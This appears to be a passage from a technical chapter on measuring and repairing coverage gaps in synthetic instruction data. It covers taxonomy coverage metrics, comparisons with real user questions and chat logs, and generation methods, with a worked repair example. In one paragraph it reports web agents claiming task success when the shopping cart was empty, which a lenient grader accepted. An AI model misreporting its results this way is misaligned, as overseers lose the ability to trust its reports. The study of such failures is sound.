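| 1 | Safety | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | Overdose | 12 | 9 | 75% |
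| 3 | Overdose in a toddler | 48 | 18 | 37.5% |

The dataset looks complete at the top level but lacks 30 of the 48 narrowest entries. If every level-2 entry has four children, 12 of those 30 belong to the three missing level-2 entries, so the developer can start with those three. The developer could not have identified them from an average distance or a vocabulary score.

An entry with one item counts the same toward the ratio as an entry with a thousand, unless the developer sets a higher threshold. Sampling can also make an entry look empty. Davidson and colleagues measured coverage on 1,000 items from each dataset, although their synthetic datasets had 512,000 items each. A subject that makes up one item in 1,000 would be missing from a sample that size 37% of the time, even though the full dataset had about 512 items on it.

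On this measure, the full Simula system's advantage over real datasets grew at deeper levels of the trees. Davidson and colleagues infer that the real data misses large parts of each subject, provided that the trees describe the subject fully. The "real" datasets were benchmarks written by people, such as school mathematics problems and law exam questions, rather than samples of what users ask.

### Comparing with real questions

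*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compares synthetic questions with those of actual users, as part of building a chatbot for students at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered. The questions were meant to test a document search system, not to train a model to follow instructions, so the comparison shows what a generator leaves out but not how those omissions would affect a model trained on its questions.

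Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the synthetic ones, while thesis procedures accounted for 1.2% and 6.3%. The synthetic set underrepresented schedules and overrepresented thesis procedures, but neither subject was a coverage gap because the set included questions on both, with about 150 on schedules. The academic calendar was a gap because it accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the synthetic ones.

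A single summary score doesn't distinguish a missing category from an underrepresented one. Kucia and Gawlik used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of proportions are identical and 1 bit when they don't overlap, and got 0.203. The missing calendar category contributes about 0.038 bits and the shortage of questions about schedules contributes almost exactly the same amount, so one has to look at the individual categories to see which is the gap.

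The difference in size between the two sets doesn't explain the mismatch. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 synthetic questions, and these typically differed from the full synthetic set by only 0.016 bits. The samples already covered 93% of the synthetic set's 17 categories. Generating more questions added more documents but hardly any new kinds of need.

The synthetic set also lacked questions that the system couldn't answer, because the generator wrote each question from a document that contained the answer. For 49% of the students' questions, no single page in the collection held the answer, because the student needed live or personal information or had asked something too vague. An instruction dataset generated from documents in this way would contain no examples of telling users that the information isn't available.

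In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) found gaps in how queries are written rather than in their subjects. They compared 1,000 real queries from the search logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia with three synthetic sets of the same size, also made for testing document search. Single words made up 8.8% of the real queries, 0.2% of one synthetic set and none of the other two. GPT-5.2 wrote the first set with real queries in its prompt as examples of style, but its queries averaged 21.5 words, compared with 7.0 for the real ones.

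For the second set, GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened these queries to keyword phrases. Their average length, 6.5 words, was close to that of the real queries, so checking only the average would not have revealed that very short and very long queries were underrepresented. Only 0.5% had 16 words or more, compared with 6.6% of the real queries. The rewriting prompt specified 5 to 10 words, which probably explains much of the gap.

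These omissions led to an overestimate of how often a language model's help was needed to find a relevant article. More than 90% of the synthetic queries appeared to need it, but in real use, ordinary search found nothing for 27.8% of queries.

Kucia and Gawlik's student questions came from a survey because the chatbot had no users yet, but people don't word survey answers exactly as they word real queries. *CASTLE* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Airbnb asked people before a launch what they would type into a search box. Entries of nine words or more made up 27.6% of the survey answers but only 10.0% of the later real queries, while entries of one or two words made up 15.6% of the answers and 34.9% of the queries. The survey matched the real queries much more closely on the kinds of features people wanted, with a divergence of 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match.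 Surveys may therefore be more useful for finding missing subjects than missing forms of wording.

### Comparing with chat logs

Chat logs are closer to instruction data than search queries are. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) selected 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a user spent at least four turns on one task, and gave the same tasks to simulated users. They were again testing chatbots, but developers can use the same kind of simulation to write multi-turn training data.

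The table compares the real users with four simulators. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 had only the persona of "a human user", while UserLM was trained on WildChat to write users' messages.

| Users | Words per conversation | Variety of vocabulary | Rate of language errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 150 | 59.0 | 9.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 418 | 112.4 | 2.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 153.4 | 9.91 |
| Gemma 3 | 309 | 112.6 | 2.00 |
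| UserLM | 90 | 21.4 | 10.77 |

The three prompted models used vocabulary that was about twice as varied as real users' or more, so the simulations would have scored higher on a vocabulary measure. But simulated users generally told the chatbot more about themselves, expressed joy more often and gave much more positive feedback. Liu and colleagues conclude that the simulations lacked much of the friction of real conversations, such as missing context and dissatisfaction. A student model trained on them would see few users who write "no, shorter" without explanation.

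Simulated users disclosed information about themselves less realistically when they were given a persona suited to the task. Liu and colleagues scored how far these disclosures departed from those of real users, with 0 for an exact match. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 49.6 with a generic persona to 77.7 with a tailored one, and GPT-5.2's rose from 58.0 to 91.5. UserLM scored 22.7, though some of the test conversations came from the same log as its training data. It seems that a model with a detailed persona recites the details, whereas real users leave most such details out.

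This comparison can't reveal missing subjects, because every simulated user received a real user's task. *WildChat* (2024) describes a method that could reveal them. Its researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 7B on each of several instruction datasets, including Alpaca and WildChat, and measured the probability each copy assigned to the opening requests in the other datasets. If a model trained on one dataset assigns high probability to another's requests, the first dataset covers the second fairly well. The model trained on WildChat came close to the best scores on Alpaca, so WildChat seems to cover much of what Alpaca contains.

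To find Alpaca's gaps, a developer could sort WildChat's requests by the probability that a model trained on Alpaca assigns to each, then read the least probable ones. An average score would not be enough, because a kind of request that makes up one in 10,000 hardly affects it, and typing errors also make requests less probable. Counting languages also reveals a large gap, since WildChat has more than 100 prompts in each of 68 languages and Alpaca's meta-prompt specifies only English.

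### Why real data can be both narrower and wider

Davidson and colleagues found that real data covers less than synthetic data, while Kucia and Gawlik found real questions that the synthetic set lacked. Both findings can be true because the studies measure coverage against different reference lists. Suppose a taxonomy has ten entries, and a synthetic dataset covers nine of them and nothing else. Real users ask about five of the ten and about three things outside the taxonomy. The real data then covers 50% of the taxonomy and the synthetic data covers 90%. But the real data covers all eight things users ask about, while the synthetic data covers at most five of them (63%).

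The Warsaw questions show both patterns. The synthetic questions drew on 165 pages and the students' questions on 53, partly because there were more synthetic questions. The students' questions were also more concentrated, with 44.4% going to their top three pages, compared with 15.1% for the synthetic set. A quarter of the students' questions that could be answered from a page were about the university calendar, but the generator wrote none in that category.

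*Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) also found that web data for training speech models was mostly about entertainment, sport, religion and social life. Synthetic data added science, health, education and finance, which were largely missing from the web data. A generator can spread data evenly over a list of subjects. People return to the same few subjects, but they also raise some that the list leaves out.

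### When the same list makes and checks the data

If a developer checks a dataset against the same taxonomy used to generate it, the check will miss any subject the taxonomy lacks, such as poisoning. The dataset can score 100% and still have the gap. Having the model write a new taxonomy for the check may not help much, since it is likely to omit the same subjects.

Simula's tree of harmful online content lacked about a quarter of the experts' entries. A dataset with an item for every entry in that tree would have a Level Ratio Coverage of 100% when measured against the tree, but might cover only about three quarters of the experts' list.

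The labelling step can also hide items that don't fit the taxonomy, because it links each item to the *most relevant* entry. A stray question about poisoning might end up under "side effects". A developer could instead allow the answer "none of these" and read the items given that label. Kucia and Gawlik avoided the problem by deriving their categories from the students' questions before labelling the synthetic ones. Categories derived from the synthetic questions would not have included the academic calendar.

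A test set can be circular in the same way. GLAN's own test draws its questions from the same 126 disciplines as the training data. It can reveal that the student model is weak in a listed discipline, such as radiology, but not that the list is missing one, such as parenting, even if that is the discipline users care about most.

### Looking outside the pipeline

**A different model** is the easiest source of a second opinion. Davidson and colleagues suggest repeating their test with one model writing the trees and another judging them, which should reduce any tendency of a model to rate its own output favorably. This helps less with omissions, because models are trained on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's output. If two models each miss a quarter of the entries, the share that both miss is about 6% if their errors are independent, but can be as high as 25% if they aren't.

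An outside taxonomy, such as a list of diagnoses or a national classification of occupations, is a stronger check because its makers did not help generate the data. But it was built for another purpose. The experts' tree of harmful content, for example, draws on platforms' content policies and was meant for moderating posts. It can show that a dataset lacks a type of abuse, but it was not designed to distinguish a calm user from a frightened one.

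Comparing two separate lists also gives a rough estimate of how many entries are missing from both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. For every 100 sound entries in the experts' tree of harmful content, Simula's tree had about 161, of which 75 matched. If the two lists missed entries independently, Simula found about 75% of all sound entries, which would total about 161/0.75, or 215. Together the lists contain about 187, so nearly 30 are missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because well-known harms are more likely to be on both lists and the experts' tree may have been in the model's training data.

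User logs are the best source of situations that no designer thought of, but one log isn't enough. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, shows that WildChat has a distinctive cluster of requests for image-generation prompts when compared with LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has its own distinctive clusters about chemistry. Logs also become outdated, and *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) tests for this by training models on prompts from one period or group of users and evaluating them on prompts from another. People also stop asking for things that a product has failed to do, so the requests that would reveal its gaps can gradually disappear from its log.

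Incident reports can reveal serious cases even when they are rare in traffic. An average accuracy score, for example, could easily have hidden the errors of Nikon's blink detector. But reports come only after a failure, and only if somebody recognises it and complains. Davidson and colleagues consider waiting for failures untenable in safety-critical systems.

Experts can name dangers before anyone has reported them. They are less reliable at predicting how people without their training will describe those dangers, so they should review real messages as well as a list of topics. In the case of the toddler who has swallowed ibuprofen, a poison centre's call records might be more useful than a chatbot log or a medical syllabus, because the centre handles such emergencies every day and its callers include parents who don't know how many tablets are missing.

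## How gaps are filled

A developer who reads a poison centre's call records may learn that the training data lacks examples of frightened parents. The developer then has to make the teacher model write about them more often or change the rule that excludes them. But developers can't request a situation they don't know is missing, so addressing an unknown gap requires material or tests from outside the pipeline, or a change in what the teacher writes generally.

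### Adding a seed or a leaf by hand

The easiest way to fill a gap is to write one more seed task. In Self-Instruct, a 176th seed would appear in about 3% of later requests, always alongside seven examples on other subjects. If the new seed were about poisoning, the teacher model might generate hundreds of questions on the subject or very few. A developer who adds poisoning as a leaf in a taxonomy can set the number of questions directly.

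Both repairs take minutes of writing plus the cost of generation. They can add situations that are rare or absent in the data, but only if the developer can name those situations and the filters let the new items through.

The best evidence for additions chosen by hand is Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, in which adding a few hundred harmful requests with safe answers to the training data made a student model much safer. People wrote those requests, so the experiment didn't test whether a teacher model can produce equally good ones from a single example. The *Qwen-Scope* comparison of targeted and untargeted generation supports the idea behind adding a leaf to a taxonomy, which is to target generation at a specific gap.

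### Listing weak points

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, added a list of weak points to Self-Instruct. They wrote down 20 types of question that a fixed model can't answer or may answer wrongly, such as those that require legal expertise, real-time information or knowledge of future events. They called the method Topic-Guided Red-Teaming Self-Instruct ("red-teaming" means deliberately looking for a system's failures). It works as follows:

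1. The teacher, LLaMA 65B, proposes topics for each type, such as "water".
2. The program removes duplicate topics.
3. The teacher writes instructions that combine a type with a topic.
4. The same model answers them, guided by 16 written principles and five worked examples. In one example, the user asks who is president of the United States in 2025, and the assistant explains that its knowledge ends in 2021.

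The list of 20 short descriptions produced 99,121 targeted prompts, in addition to 267,597 from ordinary Self-Instruct. After filtering, 67,250 targeted pairs and 191,628 ordinary ones remained, so the list accounted for 26% of the training data. Ordinary prompts mostly triggered the principles about reasoning and creativity, while targeted prompts more often triggered those about reciting knowledge and giving balanced views.

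The effect of the targeted prompts on the student, Dromedary, is unknown, because Sun and colleagues' main results don't include a version trained without them. Dromedary scored 0.91 on a harmlessness test, compared with 0.76 for an Alpaca model of the same size, but the 16 principles could explain that difference.

This method covers known weaknesses, including types of question that are completely absent from the original data. Pairing types with topics can also produce specific cases that nobody listed, but a type that isn't on the list of 20 will probably stay missing. The list can also become outdated. Many assistants can now search the web, so training one to say that it can't know today's news would make it worse.

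### Generating from the student's errors

A developer can find a student model's weak points by testing it, then generate data for whatever it gets wrong. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the Infinity Instruct dataset this way in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing*. They collected about 7 million existing instructions, labelled them with 21,378 tags and chose 1.2 million as seeds, favouring those that had rare tags or were hard for a small model. A teacher model rewrote the seeds in the style of Evol-Instruct. They then gave a trained student a set of diagnostic questions with reference answers. A stronger model compared the student's answers with the references, identified the missing knowledge or skill, and wrote new questions to teach it.

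Du and colleagues separated the effect of seed choice from that of data quantity by training Llama 3 8B on a random sample of the original pool and on an equally large sample of the chosen seeds. The chosen seeds raised the score from 4.5 to 6.4 on AlpacaEval and from 3.5 to 3.9 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests. They were also harder, so the gain may not come from better coverage. There is no such comparison for the diagnosis step. The full dataset of about 1.5 million items did much better than older datasets, but that doesn't show what diagnosis contributed.

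This repair also leaves gaps. The prompt for writing remedial questions, printed in Du and colleagues' earlier report, requires questions in English, mostly difficult ones that combine several areas of knowledge. Hard questions are a poor remedy for a student model that fails to detect when a user is frightened. Du and colleagues also dropped tags used fewer than 100 times as noise, then defined rare tags as those used fewer than 200 times. A subject with 60 examples among 7 million therefore has no tag of its own and can't qualify as rare, though its examples could still be selected for being hard.

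*Mage-VL-Cowork* (Microsoft's Mage team, 2026) expanded a taxonomy of skills based on a student's weaknesses. The student, a 4-billion-parameter agent, operates a computer through its screen and a terminal. Another agent explored desktop applications and listed the small skills they require. The first round of training data spread tasks evenly over these skills. The team then evaluated the student, added or refined skills where it was weak, and generated more tasks and demonstrations for them. After three rounds, the data had 293,806 tasks covering 6,915 skills.

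Repeated rounds are affordable only if each task is cheap. The Mage team lowered the cost from $0.906 to $0.158 per task by building a reusable procedure for each skill instead of having an agent construct every task from scratch. At those rates, the whole set would cost about $46,000 instead of $266,000, excluding the initial work on the procedures. The student eventually completed 66.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop work. But the team don't report results for a student trained on the same number of tasks from the unexpanded taxonomy, so the effect of the expansion is unknown.

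A program can also change the seeds during training. *SEDI-INSTRUCT* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) regularly finds the batch of examples that is changing the student model most, and adds instructions from that batch to the seed pool if they differ enough from the existing seeds. It removes a seed if the duplicate filter often rejects instructions generated from it. With the same teacher and 30,164 items from each method, the student trained on SEDI-INSTRUCT data averaged 46.9 on four tests, and the student trained on Self-Instruct data averaged 46.1. The paper's headline gain of 5.2% is the average of the relative gains on the tests, and most of it comes from one test, where the score rose from 4.6 to 5.4. The method also used 36% fewer calls to the teacher because it loosened the duplicate filter. Since it changed both the seeds and the filter, the comparison can't show that better seeds caused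 the gain.

Replacing seeds could even create a new gap. The lowest-scoring seeds, which would be removed first, included writing a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) and sorting a list of numbers. High-scoring seeds included writing a recommendation letter. Sorting tasks resemble one another, so a rule that rewards seeds for generating varied tasks gives sorting seeds low scores, however useful they are.

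### Why errors reveal only what the evaluation tests

Error-driven repair generates data only when a model answers a test question wrongly and a grader marks the answer as wrong.

Du and colleagues drew their diagnostic questions from the same distribution as the seeds. If one seed in 10,000 concerned poisoning, a set of 5,000 diagnostic questions would include none on poisoning about 61% of the time. If the seeds contained no poisoning questions, a larger diagnostic set wouldn't help, because the procedure can only find what the student failed to learn from the seeds.

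A lenient grader also hides errors. The usual grader for WebVoyager, a test of web browsing, is given only the last screenshot and told to believe the agent's account. Mage rebuilt the websites offline and checked which pages an agent had visited and what had changed in the site's database. Five agents scored 12.8 to 33.1 points below their published results. Some of the difference may come from the rebuilt websites, but Mage also found agents that reported success when the shopping cart was empty. A repair loop that used the lenient grader would count those attempts as successes and generate no extra practice for them.

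Kim and colleagues found that their finished student model complied with harmful requests, a gap their loop had missed. The loop didn't measure safety, only how much a batch changed the model and how varied the examples generated from a seed were.

Error-driven repair can fix a blind spot only when the test questions come from a different source than the training data. For example, 200 messages from a poison centre could expose a weakness that nobody had listed. The developer should then generate examples that target the underlying weakness, not just variations on the 200 messages, because when Anthropic trained a model on near copies of a test, much of the underlying misbehaviour remained. Some errors don't indicate a gap in the data, because a small student model may fail at a task however many examples it has seen.

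### Starting from documents and real requests

*From Real to Synthetic* introduces SynthQuestions, a dataset of a million instructions grounded in web pages. For each of a set of real requests, the program first finds a related web page, and Llama 3 70B describes who might have read the page and why they asked. These become worked examples for Llama 3 8B, which receives a new web page, describes a user with a motive, and writes what that user would ask. Each instruction needs separate model calls for the situation, the request, a quality score and the answer.

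The paper has the cleanest ablation of the methods here. All four students in this table trained on 100,000 instructions.

| Source of the instructions | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, with extra mathematics and code documents | 15.63 | 58.30 |
| Web pages only | 15.50 | 50.34 |
| No documents, similar real requests as examples | 10.85 | 45.26 |
| No documents, random real requests as examples | 10.64 | 43.77 |

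The benefit of grounding can't have come from a stronger model, because the 8-billion-parameter model wrote the grounded instructions and the 70-billion-parameter model wrote the ungrounded ones. The grounded set had also passed a quality filter, which may have contributed. The first two rows come closest to a test of filling a known gap. Adding mathematics and code documents, while keeping the number of items the same, raised the mathematics score by eight points and barely changed the general score.

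This approach suits known gaps on subjects that existing documents cover, even if the teacher model would never generate text about those subjects unprompted. It can also fill some gaps the designers hadn't noticed, because web pages include subjects they didn't list.

But the filters in *From Real to Synthetic* exclude much of what makes real requests useful. The paper kept only the first message of each English conversation. A model then scored these requests on seven criteria, including specificity and technical accuracy, and only those with full marks became examples. That left 29,000 of 690,000, about 4%. A frightened parent's request for help would probably have failed on specificity if the parent didn't know how many tablets were missing.

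The generated users also reflect the documents. According to one page about thyroid cancer tests, more than 20% of people have a thyroid lump that a doctor can feel. From that page, the model generated a user who was a medical researcher designing a diagnostic tool, though it could have generated one who had just found a lump. To fill a gap in the kinds of user, a developer would have to specify the user as well as the document.

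### Asking for several candidates, or unlikely ones

A repair can also target the teacher model's habits instead of a particular gap. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the sameness in a chat model's output to the human ratings used in its training, because raters favour familiar text. In an example from the slides for *SimpleStrat*, a model playing rock, paper, scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100. Asking that model once for three different moves should be a much better way to get "paper" than asking it for one move a hundred separate times.

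*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, by Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, describes two ways to get diverse responses from a model. The model can list all the candidates in one pass, or it can produce them one at a time while seeing the earlier ones, much as Persona Generators does with its outlines. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes another method, which samples short plans at a high temperature and then writes each one out at the normal temperature, so that the ideas vary more than the grammar.

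Verbalized sampling asks the model for several responses and an estimated probability for each. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) likewise requires its generator to give a probability with every idea, so a program could keep the less likely ones. These numbers are estimates the model writes as text, and they may not match the probabilities it actually assigns.

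Asking a model to list many answers seems to matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares prompts on simple questions that have many valid answers. With up to 100 answers, plain listing covered 92.4% of the possibilities for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% for GPT-4o. Adding probabilities to the same kind of prompt changed coverage to 93.8% and 87.2%. *SimpleStrat*, which divides the possible answers into groups and samples across them, reports up to five times the usual coverage on such questions.

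There is some evidence that asking for several samples in one prompt improves training data too. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compares datasets made with one sample per prompt and with twenty. The twenty-sample datasets had 25% to 28% less repetitive phrasing, and classifiers trained on them did better overall.

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that simple changes to sampling or prompting were not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code. Covering the few dozen valid answers to one question is also a much smaller task than covering everything users might ask.

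These methods need few resources, and they suit situations that the teacher can write but seldom does. They may fill a blind spot by chance, because nobody has to identify it first, but a developer can't use them to target one. They don't help with situations that a filter or the data format excludes.

### Side effects

Narrow leaves produce duplicates. If a leaf allows only 40 really different questions and the teacher writes 200, at least 160 are repeats. A strict duplicate filter removes them, but it also drops one question from useful pairs, such as the ibuprofen questions from the marathon runner and the warfarin patient. Kim and colleagues' looser limit of 0.85 would keep both. Strict filtering is also wasteful. By their count, Self-Instruct has to generate 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000, and the proportion it keeps falls as the pool grows.

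**Unrealistic cases.** A teacher model told to write something unlikely may write something no user would ask. Using an automatic judge to filter out such cases is risky. *BARE* (2025), which studies synthetic data generated from a few examples, points out that a model's output tends to look realistic when it sticks to the most common patterns. A judge looking for low-quality items may therefore mistake an unusual real one for a fake, and filtering with it could delete the rare cases that the repair was meant to add.

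Weak answers are a greater danger, because the teacher is likely to be least reliable on the subjects it rarely writes about. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Dromedary sometimes generates made-up information, which violates its own principles, and the SynthQuestions data were not checked for invented facts. Small differences in the teacher's performance can also become larger in the student. In the Mage experiments, one teacher model completed 92.0% of tasks with one set of tools and 89.6% with another, but students trained on its demonstrations completed 37.6% and 25.1% respectively. An expert should check the answers on rare, dangerous subjects.

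### A repair loop in numbers

Suppose a developer is building an assistant for questions about medicines and has a list of 50 equally weighted situations it should handle. A model assigns each of the 10,000 training items to one situation or to "none of these". A situation counts as covered if it has at least five items. Seven have fewer, so coverage is 43/50, or 86%.

Before generating anything, the developer picks two of the seven situations at random and leaves them out of the repair. In one, a patient has taken a double dose by mistake (one item), and in the other, a user asks about a drug that doesn't exist (none). The limit is 1,200 new items. The developer uses 1,000 of them for the other five situations, 200 each, and keeps 200 in reserve.

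| Situation | First count | Generated | Kept after checks | Second count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler has swallowed tablets | 0 | 200 | 130 | 130 |
| Patient on a blood thinner wants a painkiller | 3 | 200 | 150 | 153 |
| User forgets to name the drug | 2 | 200 | 120 | 122 |
| User wants to hide a medication error | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Medicine from abroad with an unfamiliar name | 4 | 200 | 100 | 104 |

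The second count shows that one repair failed completely because the pipeline's safety filter deleted every request the teacher wrote about hiding errors. For this situation only, the developer replaces that filter with a check that the answer is safe, then generates the remaining 200 items and keeps 100. Coverage is now 48/50, or 96%, and the dataset has 600 new items. A pharmacist read 700 items to approve those 600, which took 35 hours at three minutes each.

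Higher coverage doesn't prove that the student has improved, so the developer trains three students from the same base model: one on the original data, one on the repaired data, and one on the original data plus 600 ordinary items. The third student shows whether extra data alone explains the result. The same teacher writes the ordinary items and the same pharmacist checks them, so better answers can't explain it either. People who haven't seen the generated items write the test questions.

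| Test questions | Original data | 600 ordinary items added | 600 repair items added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five repaired situations (200 questions) | 40% | 42% | 78% |
| Two held-out situations (80 questions) | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| Other 43 situations (430 questions) | 85% | 85% | 83% |

Of the 38-point gain on the targeted situations, the repair accounts for 36 points (78 minus 42), because extra data alone added two. The gain on the held-out situations is eight answers out of 80, which could easily be chance. The developer would need about 400 questions for each student to reliably detect a true gain of ten points. The two-point drop on the other situations could also be chance, but the developer should read those answers in case the student has become too cautious.

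The developer can now repair the two held-out situations as well. After that, the developer can't use them to test whether the repair carries over to situations it didn't target, so the next round needs new held-out situations, preferably from real messages that match none of the 50 descriptions.
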